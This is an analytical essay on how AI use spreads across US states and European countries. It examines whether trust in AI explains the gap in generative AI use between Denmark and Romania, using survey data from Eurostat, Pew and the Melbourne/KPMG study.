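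Jobs related to a new technology spread more slowly than its use. In *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2025) traced new technologies through patents, job advertisements and companies' calls with investors. More than half of the technologies with the greatest economic impact came from Silicon Valley and the north-eastern United States. Hiring related to a new technology took around 50 years to spread fully across the country, and skilled jobs stayed near the place of invention longest.

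There is also good evidence that people copy their friends. Using Facebook data, Bailey, Johnston and colleagues (2022) found in *Peer Effects in Product Adoption* that when someone replaced a lost or broken phone, their friends became more likely to buy a new phone too. Since such accidents are largely random, the friends' purchases were probably a response to the new phone rather than a sign of shared tastes.

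A similar study of AI assistants could use Facebook's published index of friendships between places. If programmers in towns where people have many friends in San Francisco used Claude more than programmers with similar jobs and pay elsewhere, those contacts would be a likely reason. The evidence would be stronger if the gap opened just after a new product came out and then shrank.

### Narrowing between states, but not between countries

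Low-use states have been gaining on high-use ones. The Gini coefficient for the states, which would be 0 if use per person were equal, fell from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. Anthropic estimated that the states could have equal use per person in two to five years.

That estimate assumes that each state's distance from equal use shrinks by the same factor every three months:

ln(AUI now) = β × ln(AUI three months earlier)

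The simplest estimate of β was 0.77. At that rate, 90% of the distance would disappear in a little over two years. But random error makes this estimate too small, because a state whose August figure was too high by chance will usually have a lower one in November, even if nothing has changed. Anthropic corrected for this by using each state's mix of jobs to predict its August figure. The corrected estimates of β were between 0.86 and 0.89, which would mean the same narrowing takes four to five years. A β of 1 would mean no narrowing, and one of the corrected estimates was barely distinguishable from 1, while the other was not distinguishable from it.

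Utah could also have affected the result. If its index had dropped from 3.78 to 1.5 because abusive traffic stopped, that alone would have lowered the Gini coefficient by about 0.03.

The narrowing continued more slowly in the next sample. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) gives a coefficient of 0.29 for February 2026, down from a slightly revised 0.31, and now estimates that use will be roughly equal in five to nine years. The share of the ten highest-use states fell from 40% to 38% (Anthropic, 2026).

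Anthropic's January report, citing Kalyani and colleagues, described the original pace as roughly ten times that of important twentieth-century technologies. The comparison is unfair because the 50 years in Kalyani and colleagues' work refer to hiring, while Anthropic measures conversations. Hiring can spread much more slowly than use, since a town may need decades to build a software industry, while anyone can open a website in a minute.

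The narrowing is consistent with closeness mattering most for early and heavy use of a product, and less as more people hear about it. It could also have a simpler explanation, that Claude became more useful to people who don't program. Between November and February, however, the Gini coefficient across countries rose from 0.46 to 0.50. People abroad have presumably heard about Claude too, so the countries that remain behind probably lack something other than contacts in San Francisco.

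## Denmark and Romania: trust in AI and use of AI

Danes are nearly three times as likely as Romanians to use generative AI, but in the best available comparison they don't trust AI more. This counts against the suggestion by Anthropic's researchers that differences in trust explain such gaps, although the result depends heavily on how trust is defined in a survey.

### Four meanings of trust

People can believe that AI works without believing that it is safe. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, carried out for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Of those surveyed, 65% believed in AI's technical ability, while 52% thought it was safe, secure and ethical. In Finland, half thought AI systems provide a helpful service, but only a third thought they were safe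 and secure to use.

Trust in AI is separate from trust in those who regulate it. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, found that 89% of respondents in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece.

Other surveys measure general trust in institutions, such as parliament and the courts, without mentioning AI. Such trust can be hard to separate from confidence in AI's regulators. Only 46% of Indian adults told Pew that they had heard even a little about AI. At least 43% of Indian adults must therefore have expressed trust in its regulation without saying that they had heard of it, and they were probably expressing trust in their government.

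Gillespie and colleagues mainly measure trust by people's willingness to rely on an AI system or share information with it, which any of these beliefs could affect. The measure also covers more than AI assistants, because only about a quarter of respondents answered about generative AI. The others answered about AI in healthcare, AI in recruitment or AI in general.

### Equal trust, unequal use

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, October 2026) compares Denmark and Romania, the EU countries with the highest and lowest use of generative AI. It takes data on use from Eurostat's survey, on trust in AI from the Melbourne study, and on trust in institutions from the Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey. Eurostat surveyed around 330,000 people in 2025, face to face, by phone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using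 generative AI tools* (2026).

| Measure | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Used generative AI in the previous three months | 48.4% | 17.8% |
| Trust in AI, out of 7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Think current laws and safeguards for AI are adequate | 36% | 47% |
| Have confidence in the government's use of AI | About 71% | About 43% |
| Tend to trust the government | 59% | 31% |
| Tend to trust parliament | 67% | 25% |
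| Tend to trust the legal system | 90% | 45% |

Danes are far more likely than Romanians to trust the government (by 28 percentage points), parliament (42) and the legal system (45). Yet Romanians trust AI as much as Danes do, or slightly more. 45% of Romanians and 41% of Danes were willing to trust it, but with about 1,000 respondents in each country, that difference could be due to chance.

Romania's higher trust in AI could also come from having too many graduates in the sample. In the Romanian sample, 56% had a degree, compared with about a fifth of Romanian adults. Across all 47 countries, 52% of graduates trusted AI, compared with 39% of people without a degree. If that difference holds in Romania, a sample with the right share of graduates would put Romanian trust at about 40%, almost the same as in Denmark. Trust would then not explain the 31-point gap in AI use between the two countries.

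General trust in institutions is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lucau and colleagues show that it doesn't go with trust in AI, but Danes both trust institutions more and use AI more than Romanians do. People who trust the state may worry less about what happens to their data, or countries with trusted institutions may just have better schools and employers. The gap in use also matches a difference in one attitude to AI, since 86% of Danes have a positive view of robots and AI at work, compared with 55% of Romanians.

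### Skills and opportunities

Lucau and colleagues think digital skills and opportunities to use AI at work and in education explain the gap in AI use better than trust does. In a 2024 Eurobarometer survey, 89% of Danes and 56% of Romanians said they were skilled enough to use recent digital technologies in daily life. According to Eurostat, people in the two countries also differ in what they use AI for.

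| Purpose | Denmark | Romania | Denmark ÷ Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 34.8% | 14.9% | 2.3 |
| Work | 27.2% | 5.2% | 5.2 |
| Formal education | 17.9% | 3.4% | 5.3 |

In relative terms, the gap is widest at work and in education, where employers and teachers can bring people into contact with AI. But as Lucau and colleagues acknowledge, these figures don't explain why Romanians use AI less. A clerk who could use ChatGPT at work but chooses not to is counted the same as one whose employer forbids it.

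Formal education makes a much larger relative difference in Romania. The next table covers people aged 25 to 54.

| Level of education | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.6% | 3.4% |
| Medium | 45.5% | 15.3% |
| High | 66.7% | 44.7% |

The share of people in this age group with a degree is also roughly 22 points higher in Denmark, but this accounts for a fairly small part of the gap in AI use. If 22% of Romanians in the age group moved from medium to high education and used AI at the same rate as those who already have high education, Romanian use would rise by about 6.5 points. The gap in this age group is more than 30 points, so most of it is between Danes and Romanians with the same level of education.

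Skills could explain that remaining gap, but the evidence is mixed. In the Melbourne study, Danes and Romanians rated their knowledge of AI equally, and Romanians were more confident that they could use it effectively, though the surplus of graduates may have raised their scores. Eurostat found that 80.4% of computing professionals in Denmark used generative AI, compared with 25.4% in Romania, and Romanian computing professionals can hardly lack digital skills. The Romanian figure may come from a small number of people, but if it is right, something other than skills, perhaps their employers, must be holding them back.

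Van Noordt, a researcher quoted in Telegrafi's *which countries use the most generative AI tools across Europe?*, also considers AI literacy a big factor. He thinks people's practical skills and digital culture matter more than government policy, because many countries with strong policy documents have very low use. That is a reason to doubt that policy documents increase use, but it doesn't by itself show that skills do.

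Because the comparison covers only two countries, any trait on which Denmark leads could explain the gap in AI use equally well. Denmark is also richer, for example, and more of its people work at computers all day. Lucau and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the skills explanation, not as proof of it. The comparison is more useful for showing that people in one country can use AI much more than people in another without trusting it more.

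### Other European countries

Other countries at the top and bottom of the European ranking show the same pattern. The use figures below come from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026). The trust scores come from Gillespie and colleagues, who did not survey Malta (47% use) or Bulgaria (23%).

| Country | Used generative AI, 2025 | Trust in AI, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% | 4.4 |
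| Denmark | 48% | 3.8 |
| Estonia | 47% | 4.0 |
| Switzerland | 47% | 4.1 |
| Finland | 46% | 3.2 |
| Italy | 20% | 3.9 |
| Romania | 18% | 4.1 |

Norway has high trust and high use, but Finland has the lowest trust of all 47 countries and more than twice Italy's use. The correlation between trust and use across the seven countries in the table is about zero. The table compares countries with very high and very low use, so a strong effect of trust should be visible, but seven countries are too few to rule out a modest one.

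### Why poorer countries report more trust and more use

The worldwide results look different. Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI and 80% used it at least every few months, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies. Across the 47 countries, the correlation between trust scores and rates of use is about 0.87.

Microsoft's telemetry ranks countries by AI use in nearly the reverse order of the Melbourne study. In that study, 83% of South Africans and 53% of Americans used AI, while Microsoft estimated 19.3% and 26.3% for the first half of 2025. Microsoft's method may miss many people who use only phones, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

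A more likely reason is that the Melbourne study recruited people online. Pew interviewed people face to face in most of the poorer countries at around the same time, so its results can be used to check this. In the table, the share who had heard of AI comes from Poushter and colleagues, and the other figures come from the Melbourne study.

| Country | Had heard at least a little about AI | Used AI at least every few months | Trust in AI, out of 7 | Graduates in the online sample |
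|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 46% | 92% | 5.2 | 87% |
| Nigeria | 61% | 92% | 5.3 | 78% |
| South Africa | 61% | 83% | 4.6 | 46% |
| Brazil | 69% | 82% | 4.4 | 48% |
| United States | 95% | 53% | 3.8 | 56% |
| Germany | 96% | 51% | 3.5 | 31% |

In India, twice as many people apparently used AI as had heard of it. The Melbourne study asked about intentional use of AI tools, so its Indian respondents can't be typical of Indian adults, even if a few people use ChatGPT without knowing that it is AI. The German and American figures don't have this problem.

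Online samples probably exaggerate trust in AI as well as use of it. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. An online survey misses the people least likely to use AI or to have an opinion about it in a country where half the population is offline, but reaches both enthusiasts and sceptics where nearly everyone is online.

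Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that their samples in emerging economies contain too many graduates. They report that the differences between countries remain after they adjust for age and education. But the adjustment compares Nigerian graduates who answer online surveys with German graduates who do the same, so it can't show what Nigerians without internet access think.

In Romania, the two surveys differ partly because the online sample included more graduates. Eurostat found that 42.7% of Romanian graduates aged 25 to 64 used generative AI, compared with 11.9% of people with a medium level of education. If 56% of Eurostat's respondents had been graduates, as in the online sample, the Romanian rate would have been about 29% instead of 17.8%. The Melbourne figure was 62%, so most of the difference must have other causes. The Melbourne question covered any AI tool, and online panels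 may attract AI users. In Denmark, where the online sample was closer to the population, the two surveys gave 57% and 48%.

Some of the difference in attitudes may still be real. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, Gillespie suggests that AI offers people in emerging economies greater relative benefits and opportunities. For example, someone who lives far from a doctor may gain more from medical advice by phone than someone who lives near a clinic.

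Pew's results suggest a much weaker divide between rich and poor countries. In the United States, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 48% in Brazil, 31% in Kenya, 29% in Germany and 19% in India. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%. Concern isn't the opposite of trust, so the two surveys don't directly contradict each other.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) brings together surveys by Ipsos, Pew and others. It reports that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. In a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman, 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Ipsos and Edelman question people online, as the Melbourne study does, so their agreement with it is weaker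 support than it appears.

### How trust can matter within countries but not between them

People who trust AI more also tend to use it more. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between trust and use, which is fairly strong for survey answers. The two can be correlated among individuals even if trust explains none of the gap in use between two countries, as an invented example shows.

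| | People who trust AI | Use among people who trust AI | Use among everyone else | Use overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40% | 70% | 35% | 49.0% |
| Country B | 50% | 25% | 10% | 17.5% |

In both Denmark and Romania, people who trust AI are at least twice as likely to use it as people who don't. Trust is higher in Romania, but use is much lower. Something else, such as internet access, skills or the kind of work people do, lowers use in Romania among both groups.

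Suppose trust does lead people to use AI. Raising trust in Country A to 50% would then add only 3.5 percentage points to its use, because a tenth of the population would go from a 35% chance of using AI to a 70% chance. Raising trust in Country B to 100% would bring its use to 25%, about half of Country A's. A factor can therefore affect individuals in every country and still explain little of why countries differ.

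Lucau and colleagues limit their conclusions to Danes and Romanians as groups, which avoids the ecological fallacy of drawing conclusions about individuals from national averages. Their comparison doesn't show that a Romanian who distrusts AI is as likely to use it as one who trusts it.

The reverse mistake is to treat the 0.48 correlation as an explanation of national differences. It is also calculated across people from all 47 countries, so part of it may come from differences between enthusiastic online samples in poorer countries and more typical samples in richer ones. Calculating the correlation separately for each country would remove this problem.

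### Does trust lead to use, or use to trust?

Trust and use could affect each other, and both could also result from education and digital skills. Gillespie and colleagues warn that their data can't show causation.

They nevertheless call several factors in a statistical model "drivers" of trust. Confidence in AI's safeguards and in the organisations that develop and use it has by far the strongest link with trust (coefficient 0.62). The coefficients are 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for AI literacy and −0.08 for perceived risks. Together these factors account for 79% of the variation in trust, which is remarkably high for opinions. People who say they are confident that companies will use AI well, and then that they trust AI, may be giving much the same answer twice. The model also predicts trust and acceptance rather than use.

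Changes over time count against the idea that use quickly builds trust. In 17 countries that the Melbourne researchers surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. Over the same period, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, and the share worried about it rose from 49% to 62%. Lucau and colleagues cite similar figures for Denmark, where private use of generative AI rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, while an index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41.

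Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people trusted AI less because they had seen its mistakes. If so, trust should have fallen most where use rose most, but use at work rose most in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, while willingness to rely on AI fell most in Japan and Brazil. News about AI's risks could have lowered trust among people who had never used it. The researchers also surveyed different people in each of the two years, so they can't tell whether new users became more or less trusting.

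A Danish study of individuals by Agergaard and colleagues, which Lucau and colleagues summarise, found no link between experience with generative AI and trust in it. People who recognised its limits trusted it less. This suggests that a person can learn to use AI well without trusting it more. But the study compared people at one time and did not follow them as they gained experience.

In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. This might discourage people from using AI at work, or merely lead them to hide it. In the Melbourne study, 57% of employees who used AI said they had concealed it or presented its output as their own. The experiments changed what people knew about someone else's use of AI, so they don't show whether greater trust in AI would lead people to use it.

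Many people evidently use AI without trusting those who regulate it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults used chatbots and 67% distrusted the government's regulation of AI. Those figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% of adults, or about a third of chatbot users, must be in both groups.

Researchers could test separately whether use affects trust and whether trust affects use. For the first, they could give an assistant and some training to randomly chosen non-users in Romania and Denmark, and compare their trust several months later with that of other non-users. For the second, they could give randomly chosen non-users reliable information about how an assistant protects their data, and then count how many start using it. Similar results in both countries would show how trust affects individuals, but would not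 explain the gap between the countries.

### What non-users say

Most Europeans who did not use AI told Eurostat in 2025 that they had no need for it. Few gave distrust or a similar concern as their main reason.

| Main reason for not using generative AI | Share of non-users in the EU |
|---|---|
| No need | 64% |
| Did not know how to use it | 14% |
| Did not know it existed | 9% |
| Concerns about privacy or security | 7% |

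The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that 39% felt no need to use AI, and that this answer was most common in Poland and Germany. The 39% and the 64% are compatible if the first is a share of all people and the second is a share only of people who are online and don't use AI.

Lack of knowledge was a much more common reason for not using AI than privacy or security. The share of users in the EU would rise by about four or five percentage points if everyone who gave privacy or security as the main reason started using AI, and by about 14 or 15 if everyone who didn't know about AI or how to use it started using it. These are upper limits, because people who overcome one obstacle may discover another.

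Eurostat's question probably understates distrust. Someone who thinks that ChatGPT makes things up may well answer that they have no need for it, since none of the other reasons in the table fits. Others may give the same answer because they do not know what an assistant can do, such as an accountant who has never seen one summarise a contract.

Gillespie and colleagues gave employees who never used AI at work a wider choice of reasons and let them pick several. Only 12% said they didn't trust AI tools, while 58% said the tools weren't helpful or needed for their work. Another 14% didn't understand how to use them, and 14% worked where AI tools weren't approved or allowed. In some rich countries, including the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, 15% to 20% of these employees mentioned distrust. But Swedes and Americans use AI at work more than people in most of the other European countries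 that Bick and colleagues surveyed, so distrust may stop some individuals from using AI without making overall use in their country low.
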